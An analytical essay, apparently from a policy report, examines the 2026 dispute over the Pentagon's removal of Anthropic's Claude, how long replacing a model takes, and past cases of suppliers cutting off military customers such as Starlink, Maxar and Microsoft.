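The government's supporters argue that voters choose the president, and that the president and the Secretary, unlike a company's executives, answer for how the armed forces fight. They say a supplier should not forbid a military use that Congress has made lawful. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

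They add a practical argument about soldiers' safety. A commander who relies on a model has to know it will work. If its maker keeps a say over lawful uses, the commander may have to wonder in the middle of an operation whether the contract covers a task, or whether the model will refuse it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

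Anthropic's supporters start from the ordinary commercial principle that a seller may decide what to sell and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* takes this view, although it has little sympathy for the company and accuses it of campaigning against Pentagon policies that did not exist. On this view, the government was wrong to punish the refusal instead of quietly finding another supplier.

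They also deny that Anthropic had a veto. Amodei publicly agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A purely contractual limit gives the supplier a right to complain or sue, which is much less than the power to halt an operation. If the Department had no plans for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the limits would have restricted it little.

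The government can answer that a contractual limit still matters. Officials follow contracts, and a cautious lawyer might stop a lawful operation because nobody had defined "mass surveillance" precisely enough. The refusals Anthropic trains into Claude do take effect on the Department's machines, and an officer can't overrule them. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation soon after Hegseth announced it, but granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

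Anthropic's side can reply that such worries justify only choosing another product. If every refusal also excludes a developer from other contractors' work, only the richest developers can afford to refuse. The argument for deferring to elected leaders is also weaker for domestic surveillance, because the people under surveillance are the voters. Congress could settle that question by updating the law, which would be better than leaving it to a company's terms of service. Until it does, a model's developer may be one of the few parties able to object.

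The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Thayer and the Examiner both accept that a developer may decline, and Anthropic told the courts that the Department may choose its suppliers. The camps disagree about a developer that wants to sell with conditions, and about how far the government may go in removing that developer's products from other companies' work. An order that keeps Claude out of the Department's own systems is fairly close to buying elsewhere. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was a punishment, and even the government's lawyers did not defend it.

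The argument for buying elsewhere also depends on there being another supplier, and in February 2026 the Department had no other model on its classified systems.

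## What losing the model costs the customer

The Department took more than six months to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models, even though it already had contracts with three rival developers. A customer can install a new model quickly, but it takes much longer to rebuild software, obtain new approvals and change working habits that developed around the old one.

### How dependence forms

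Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure military networks, told the magazine that the swap was simple.

Replacing the model is difficult partly because other software depends on it. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relies on prompts and workflows that developers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to people familiar with the dispute, cited in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, operators would also have to change how they feed data into the model and review how they share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also use Claude widely.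 They would then have to check that the new model did what the military expected.

Prompts and tests also come to fit one model. Suppose an analyst has spent months refining a prompt until Claude reliably lists every ship named in a report. Another model may leave some ships out, and the analyst would then have to reword the prompt and test it again. The old tests may not be enough, because the analyst wrote them to catch Claude's mistakes.

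Staff learn what mistakes a model tends to make. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worries that the risk of such overtrust rises slightly just after a switch, when staff still look for Claude's errors but the new model makes different ones. The heaviest users, who have built the most elaborate workflows, are the most exposed.

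Officials also have to approve a new model before it can run on a classified system, and recertify the systems that use it. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Recertification probably takes longest, followed by rebuilding the connected software. Redoing the prompts and tests goes faster if a team has kept a good set of questions with known answers, and staff can learn a new model's faults while they use it. But recertification is the easiest step for a government to shorten, because its own officials set the rules. A ministry at war could accept the risk of using a model after a week of testing, but it can't get the connected software rebuilt that fast just by ordering it.

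A customer may not know how much it depends on a model. In February 2026 the Department was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude. Contractors had a harder time, because a program they bought from one company might use Claude through another. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said contractors might also struggle to ensure that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The time such a company needs to replace the model includes the weeks it spends finding out where its software depends on it.

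### How long people expected it to take

Just before the February deadline, Defense One's sources estimated that it might take the military three months or longer to get another model as powerful as Claude on its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace everything Claude did.

By late March the highest estimate had reached 18 months. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?* attributes an estimate of 12 to 18 months for recertification alone to Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributes an estimate of "up to 18 months" for the whole replacement to users inside the Department. Both figures may well come from the same person, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

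### The removal of Claude

The Department moved its deadline back twice.

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Memo to senior leaders, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, issued both memos. They were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo came a week after the California court suspended the first designation, which probably explains the new wording and deadline.

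Issuing orders and notices took up much of the time. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days into the second 180-day period. On 9 July its research laboratory wrote to contractors, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove all the products by 1 September. Some contractors had apparently heard earlier, but one that hadn't would have had 54 days to finish the removal.

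Davies told units to begin with the systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. She alone could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A unit seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The later deadline gave every unit almost four more weeks, which would have made some of those requests unnecessary.

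#### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States was at war with Iran when the removal began, and its forces were using Claude. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that the model's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns faster than an analyst could. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Maven, which included Claude, was helping to identify and rank targets in real time. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with people still involved in the decisions. He was describing AI in general, so his figure doesn't show how much of this work Claude did.

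The Department could not replace Claude quickly in these operations. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving them to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). An immediate ban would have deprived the military of a targeting aid in the middle of a campaign. That is the most likely reason Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months even though he called the company a danger.

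Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The government didn't need to carry out the threat. On 5 March Amodei promised that the company would supply the models "at nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required (The Washington Times, 2026). He said its top priority was making sure soldiers did not lose important tools during major combat.

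Anthropic couldn't stop the delivered copies, but it could have refused to answer questions from the people replacing Claude, and it chose not to. Amodei's statement suggests the company would not have cut off the Department during the war even if it could have. Trump's threat may have influenced him, but he had already offered to help with a transition before it.

#### What had moved by September

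The Department had not finished the move when the original 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Under Secretary Michael told reporters that it was about 90 per cent complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In Vincent's account, Michael mentioned no exemptions.

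Michael didn't explain what he was counting, and because he had led the Department's side of the dispute, he had a reason to make the change sound easy. The last tenth may also have been the hardest to move. Even so, moving 90 per cent of the work in 195 days was much faster than the estimates of 12 to 18 months implied. The Department could speed up its own approvals, and it had strong political reasons to do so.

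Switching from Claude made the Department somewhat less productive, though the evidence is anecdotal. In March, an official told Air Force Times that staff were searching some large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had done before. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code. A contractor quoted in StratNews Global's *‘Anthropic’s Claude Model The Best,’ Pentagon Staffers Reluctant To Give It Up* said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

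By September Michael was claiming the opposite, that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Both accounts could be true, since the rival models had improved since March and the users may have been comparing them with an older version of Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models.

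Some staff had put off switching from Claude or had prepared to return to it if the two sides settled. The appeals court's ruling of 25 September, which Reuters reported four days before the final deadline, made a return less likely.

The episode is good evidence of how long it takes to replace a model, but poor evidence of how much a withdrawal harms the customer, because Claude kept working until each unit had a replacement and the Department chose which systems to change first. A customer that lost a hosted model without warning would have neither advantage.

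### A hosted model and a 90-day gap

For a customer with hosted access, the harm depends on how long it has to manage without any model:

gap = replacement time − notice − remaining licence

Suppose a ministry needs 180 days to replace a hosted model. Its contract requires the developer to give 60 days' notice, and its licence runs for another 30 days after that. If the ministry starts work on the day it receives the notice, the service stops 90 days later, and the ministry has no model for the next 90 days.

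| Replacement time | Notice | Remaining licence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 60 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 180 days | None | None | 180 days |
| 540 days | 60 days | 30 days | 450 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 30 days | None |

The third row uses the 18-month estimate for Claude, and the last row describes a ministry that has already tested and approved a second model. A developer could give two ministries the same notice and leave one without a model for more than a year while barely inconveniencing the other.

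The 90-day gap overstates the loss if the ministry can move its work in stages. If it moves an equal share each day, half the work is on the new model when the service stops, and the rest moves over the next 90 days. The ministry loses the equivalent of 22.5 days of full use. It would lose less still if it moved its most urgent work first. But if nothing can move until officials approve the new model on day 180, the loss is the full 90 days.

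A government with power over the developer can also close the gap by ordering 90 more days of service on the existing terms.

### A delivered copy and seven points

A ministry that holds an unlocked copy of the model can keep using it without interruption after the developer withdraws. If the developer refuses to supply new versions, the ministry only falls behind customers who have them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale and gives a rough idea of how fast a model falls behind. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if the ministry's copy was the best model available when the dispute began, it would work as well as before but be about 7 points behind the new best model after six months and 14 after a year.

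Whether 7 points matter depends on the task. A ministry that uses the model to sort reports by subject might notice no difference, because the old model already did this well. A ministry that uses it to find security flaws in an enemy's software might notice quickly, especially if the enemy had a newer model. The index measures general ability, not performance on military tasks, so it can't show how much the difference would matter for either use.

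These examples explain why Anthropic had so little power to hurt the Department quickly. A withdrawal in February 2026 could have left the Department without any comparable model for months if it relied on hosted access. With delivered copies, it would have been about half a year behind by late August, and by then it was already using newer models from other developers.

### How dependence can weaken the threat

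The more a government depends on a model, the more it loses if the developer withdraws it. But a more dependent government will also do more to prevent the withdrawal, and it has more reason to find other suppliers before the next dispute.

In this example, which again uses invented figures, two ministries each face a 90 per cent chance that the developer can stop the model and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so if it could.

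| | Light dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the stoppage lasts | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that the stoppage lasts | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Expected harm | 21.6 | 14.4 |

The heavily dependent ministry would suffer twice as much harm from losing the model as the less dependent one, but its government is much more likely to force the developer to continue supplying it. Its expected harm is therefore a third lower, and so is its incentive to respect the usage policy.

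Officials reacted in much this way to their dependence on Claude. Michael said he had warned Hegseth about it, and that realising how much they might depend on one provider with no alternative was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Fortune, 2026). Within a week, the Department both threatened to compel Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. Michael told Vincent in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind.

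The effect is weaker for a foreign customer. A foreign army can't order an American developer to keep working, so the more the army depends on the developer, the more leverage the developer has, until the army finds another supplier. That gives the army a strong reason to look for one early or to insist on a delivered copy of the model.

### Rival developers

A rival's model limits a developer's leverage only if the customer can use that model where the work is done. In July 2025 the Department gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements like Anthropic's. Seven months later, Claude was still the only leading model on the classified networks, though Defense One counted a second, less capable model. A defence official said this was because Amazon supplied the largest share of the Department's cloud for military operations, and Anthropic's tools were the easiest to run on Amazon's computers. Google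 ran its models on its own cloud, while xAI worked with Oracle and OpenAI mainly with Microsoft.

These rivals could therefore supply the Department in principle, but none offered an immediate replacement. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February began to change that. By June the Department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Small companies also benefited. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors were suddenly calling defence AI startups.

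The next developer to object will have less leverage than Anthropic had in February. If OpenAI withdrew its models from Maven, users could move at least some of their work to Grok, which they already have. They would still have to adjust prompts and check results, but that might take days or weeks instead of six months.

To buy from several developers, the Department has to test and approve each model, pay for overlapping services and keep its prompts working on more than one model. If it skips that work, the second model may be on the network but not ready to take over. A customer can save money by building everything around the model it prefers, but it then depends on a single developer again.

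Switching suppliers may also fail to remove the restriction that caused the dispute. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it later had to amend its agreement. Scientific American reported that OpenAI added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. If every leading developer kept the same limit, a customer couldn't escape it by switching. But if one developer accepted looser terms, the customer could switch to that developer, and the Department is asking all of them to accept any lawful use.

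### Open-weight models

Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once the weights are published. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months.

At 14 points a year, a three-month lag is about 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If open-weight models stay three months behind the best model, a delivered copy that was the best when the developer stopped updating it would be no better than the best open-weight model three months later. From then on, the customer could replace it with a newer open-weight model without any developer's permission.

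Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the US military is unlikely to put one on its classified networks, so the Department may have to accept a longer lag. A smaller country at war might be more willing to use one. The lag also varies with the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

An open-weight model can shorten the gap after a hosted service stops, but only if the customer has prepared. The customer still has to approve the model, connect it to other software and retrain its staff, as with any replacement. It also needs enough suitable chips to run the model, and an army that has always relied on a developer's data centre may have none.

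## What happened when suppliers cut off a customer at war

Anthropic refused the Department's terms but never cut off its service, so evidence on cut-offs has to come from other suppliers. SpaceX, Maxar and Microsoft have each limited or stopped a service to an army at war, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven. None of them withdrew a language model, but their customers faced the same problem as an army that loses one.

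### Starlink over Kherson, 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukrainian troops use it to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine in February 2022, about ten hours after a minister asked for it, and by April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals. The terminals work only with SpaceX's satellites, and SpaceX can turn off coverage in a chosen area.

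Musk used this power around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, according to Reuters (2025). Three people familiar with the order said he told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in the south, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. The outage came without warning. One witness remembered it lasting several hours, another several days. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the army's failure to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later retook.

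SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company "would never do such a thing". Several people near the front described the outage, so it is well supported. The claim that Musk ordered it depends on the three anonymous sources, who believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack.

A separate dispute concerns Starlink coverage of Crimea in the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. If Musk's version is right, he declined to extend a service, which is closer to refusing to supply a new version of a model than to stopping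 a running copy.

SpaceX publicly acknowledged limiting Ukraine's use of Starlink. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent uses such as drone attacks. That summer the US Department of Defense signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, so the US government became a customer for the service as well as Ukraine's ally.

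### Starlink's block on Russian users, 2026

Russian forces had no contract with SpaceX but used thousands of smuggled Starlink terminals, and by January 2026 they were fitting large numbers of them to attack drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX responded with a speed limit that cut off fast-moving terminals. Ukraine's own drones stayed connected because they had access to Starshield, the encrypted military version of Starlink.

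SpaceX then worked with Ukraine on a "whitelist" that allowed only registered terminals to connect. Musk wrote on 1 February that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked (TechSpot). The Polish research institute OSW (2026) dates the cut-off of unregistered terminals to 5 February. Musk may have been referring to the speed limit, and OSW to the whitelist.

The block soon began to weaken Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine afterwards retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The timing suggests that the block helped, but doesn't show how much of the gain it caused.

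Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Russia could replace Starlink. Eight months later, Russia was still building its own satellite network, Rassvet, according to Katola's *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (2026).

### Starshield's speed limit, 2026

In October 2026 a speed limit hit Ukraine's own drones.

- 14 October: Starshield terminals on fast-moving drones lose their connections overnight. Ukrainian advisers say SpaceX gave no warning (Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026)).
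- 15 October: A Ukrainian defence official says the terminals work again, but only up to 160 km/h.
- 24 October: Ukraine's defence ministry says the limits are gone (Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*).
- 12 November: President Volodymyr Zelensky says the 160 km/h limit is back along the entire front (Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026)).
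- 27 November: Service is normal in territory Ukraine controls, but the limits remain in Russian-occupied areas (h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026)).

Accounts of the first days disagree. According to Meduza's explainer, the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h on 15 October before rising again, while Ukrainian media reported a full recovery that morning.

Soldiers could still send messages, but Zelensky said interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above the Starshield limit. The interceptors therefore could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which were hitting electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of these attack drones in November, 12 times as many as in August (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). An AI developer could similarly block one category of prompts and leave the rest of the service running.

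#### Who ordered the limit

Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House and reached leaders at the Department (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). They did not say who gave it. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" (h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026)). Sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved (Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026)).

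Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. He separately accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said this "loophole" was now closed. In November, Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that any restriction existed and had blamed a technical problem.

The limit was probably deliberate, because an accidental fault would be unlikely to return three weeks later and cap connections at exactly the same speed. A White House order is the best-supported explanation, but no official has confirmed it on the record. In mid-November, US senators were still asking who was responsible (Bellini, 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*).

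Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Ukraine resumed those attacks on 15 October, the day after the limit first appeared. If the White House imposed the limit to stop the attacks, it did not immediately succeed.

Ukraine was exploring alternatives to Starlink in 2025 but had no full replacement when the limit took effect. In *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, Axe (2026) points to an Israeli satellite system for long-range drones. His evidence includes a social media post, so the claim still needs confirmation.

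### Maxar's satellite images, 2025

Maxar is an American company whose satellites photograph the ground. Ukraine received many of its images through the Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery system (GEGD), a portal for commercial imagery that the US government has bought. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, runs the portal.

In early March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and on 6 March Ukrainian forces lost access to satellite images, as Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News. Users received notices that gave an "administrative request" as the reason and included instructions to reset their passwords, according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*.

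Maxar disabled Ukraine's accounts, but said that the US government had made the decision and that nothing had changed for its other customers (Arab News' *US aerospace firm Maxar disables satellite photos for Ukraine*). A US government agency confirmed that it had suspended access on the administration's instructions. Maxar ran the service but the government controlled the accounts, so Maxar was in the same position as a cloud company that hosts a developer's model for a government customer.

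Access began to return on 12 March, a day after talks between Ukraine and the United States, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*. The six-day gap may have done limited harm, because Ukraine could have sought images from allies or other companies. Several industry sources said that the US government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). It is unclear how many images Ukraine obtained from these sources.

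Ukraine could presumably also keep the images it had already downloaded. A week-old picture of a bridge is still useful, but one of a tank column may be worthless because the tanks may have moved. For most tasks, a delivered model loses value much more slowly than images of moving targets.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Amnesty International, the unit had collected millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a review on 15 August, noting that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use.

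In late September Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft made the decision itself, and Smith did not mention any government instruction. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft hosted the recordings but did not look at them, to protect its customer's privacy. Instead it checked its own financial records, documents and messages, which showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. A developer that has promised not to read a customer's prompts may likewise learn of a forbidden use only if someone inside the customer's organisation talks to a journalist.

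The publicity also gave the customer time to prepare. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which quotes this from The Guardian, notes that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft's announcement came about seven weeks after the article, so the unit may have lost little storage in the cut-off.

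Microsoft stopped providing the service but may not have stopped the surveillance. It also had other reasons to act, because journalists and its own staff had been criticising it for months. The New Arab reported that a dozen Microsoft employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the war. Most of V may have come from ending Microsoft's own involvement and calming its staff. C was probably small, because the company cut off only a few services and kept the rest of its Israeli business.

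### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told employees on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a drone-footage project. Thousands of employees had petitioned against the project, and several had quit over it. Google promised to continue the work until the contract ended, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018).

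Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) gave March 2019 as the end date of Google's drone contract, while Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) gave the end of 2019. Bloomberg's date fits better because Google signed the 18-month contract in September 2017. Ending in March 2019 gave the Department about nine months' notice.

Google gave up more than the $9 million its executives had said Maven was worth. The company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). The Department lost a capable supplier but continued the programme, later using Palantir's software. Google signed a new AI agreement with the Department in 2025, so its withdrawal from military AI lasted about seven years at most.

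### The F-35 "kill switch"

The suspension of aid to Ukraine in March 2025 led European newspapers to ask whether the United States could also disable the American-made F-35 stealth fighters that many of its allies fly. Two allies were publicly reconsidering their fighter purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Swiss and Belgian officials rejected the idea that the jets could be switched off remotely. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch", and Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer, reproduced the denial in *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

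TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch either, but argued that the United States could ground the jets more slowly by ending its support:

- Spare parts come from a supply chain that the US government and American companies largely control. Many sealed electronic units have to go back to designated facilities for repair.
- Mission data files help each jet identify enemy radars and plan a route around them. They depend on work done in the United States.
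- An American-controlled computer network manages maintenance and loads the mission data.

A jet without this support could fly for a while, but its pilot would be more likely to be shot down. The most dependent air forces have few other options. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher, estimated that Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35.

A supplier can gradually ground jets that it cannot disable remotely by withholding parts. As an invented example, suppose a country has 40 working jets and, without new parts, 10 per cent of those still flying become unusable each month. After seven months, it would have about 19.

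A delivered model is much less vulnerable to a cutoff, because its weights don't wear out. The chips that run it can fail, but the customer can usually replace them without the developer's help. The model's knowledge becomes outdated, much as mission data does, but the customer can put newer documents into its prompts.

Some buyers have tried to reduce their dependence in advance. Israel negotiated the right to run its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance, though it still needs outside parts. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram mission data, but the United States refused in 2009, according to an analyst quoted by TWZ. The equivalent for an AI customer would be a delivered copy of the model, with the right and the technical means to fine-tune it.

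In 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for. This resembles a developer refusing to deliver a model after a customer has signed the contract.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who could stop the service | Who decided | Notice | What stopped | How the customer replaced it | Reversed? |
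|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX | Musk, according to three anonymous sources; SpaceX disputes the report | None | Internet access in parts of the front | No replacement known | Yes, within hours or days |
| Starlink, Russian users, 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX, with Ukraine | None known | Unregistered terminals | Russia is building its own network | No known reversal |
| Starshield, Ukraine, 2026 | SpaceX | Disputed; officials point to the White House | None | Drone links above 160 km/h | Ukraine is looking for alternatives | Yes, then reimposed; now partly lifted |
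| Maxar, 2025 | Maxar and the US agency | US government | Little or none | Access to one imagery portal | Unclear; other suppliers could still operate | Yes, after six days |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft | About seven weeks, in effect | Some storage and AI services | Appears to have moved its data | No known reversal |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Unclear | Google | About nine months | Nothing before the contract ended | Other contractors | Not for that contract; new military agreement in 2025 |

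Customers with notice seem to have suffered least. Unit 8200 apparently moved its data before the cut-off, and the Department had months to find another contractor, while Ukrainian troops lost their connections during operations. But cloud storage was also easier to replace than Starlink, because several companies sell it and Starlink had no real equivalent in 2025. Seven weeks' notice would have helped Ukraine less than it helped Unit 8200, because Ukraine would have needed much longer to find a replacement.

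### Do cut-offs work only on hosted services?

All the cases in which a supplier stopped a service suggest that cut-offs work on hosted services. SpaceX, Maxar and Microsoft each controlled something the customer had to reach over a network, and the service failed as soon as the supplier blocked access.

SpaceX was able to disable Starlink terminals that Russian soldiers already had because the terminals do not work without its satellites. An AI customer should therefore ask whether its copy of a model can run without the developer. Claude Gov could, but Google's connected version of Gemini could not, even though it runs in the customer's own building.

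No supplier in these cases tried to disable a product that could run by itself, so the cases don't test the claim that cut-offs fail once the supplier has handed over the product. The claim is still plausible for a model without a lock, but the F-35 suggests it would be wrong for products that constantly need parts.

A cut-off can also stop a service without changing what the customer does. The Israeli unit appears to have taken its recordings elsewhere, and Ukraine kept attacking refineries. The Maxar suspension ended after talks, but it was a small part of a wider halt to American aid and intelligence, so it's hard to attribute any concession to the loss of images.

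### Do companies treat their own government more gently?

The Maxar and Starshield cases are weak evidence of companies' willingness to cut off a customer, since the US government made the decision in the first case and probably in the second. SpaceX's block on Russian users is also weak evidence, because those users were unauthorised and had no contract with the company.

Four company decisions remain. SpaceX, if the Reuters account is right, and Microsoft cut off foreign militaries. Google and Anthropic objected to work for their own government, but Google finished its contract and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. This fits the idea that companies act more readily against foreign customers, but four cases are too few to rule out chance. If two cut-offs fell at random among the four, both would fall on the foreign customers one time in six.

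Other differences could also explain the pattern. Google probably had no right to stop during its contract, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had delivered. SpaceX and Microsoft could switch off their services at little cost. SpaceX was paying for part of its Ukrainian service itself in 2022, so an outage there cost it little revenue.

Musk did once threaten his own government, during a quarrel with Trump in 2025, when he said that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. NASA's lawyers had to consider whether this counted as notice to end the contract, but Musk withdrew the threat. The episode suggests that a company may threaten its home government in anger but find the threat too damaging to itself to carry out.

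A supplier's government can also cut off a foreign army's access to a service when the supplier has no complaint about that army. The US government cut off Ukraine's access to Maxar images, though Maxar had made no complaint about Ukraine. Similarly, in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

These are only the cases that became public, which probably makes cut-offs look more common and more dramatic than they are. There is no cut-off to report when a supplier gets its way by privately threatening to withdraw, or when it considers withdrawing and decides against it. Even a battlefield cut-off can stay hidden, since Musk's reported order over Kherson did not become public for almost three years.
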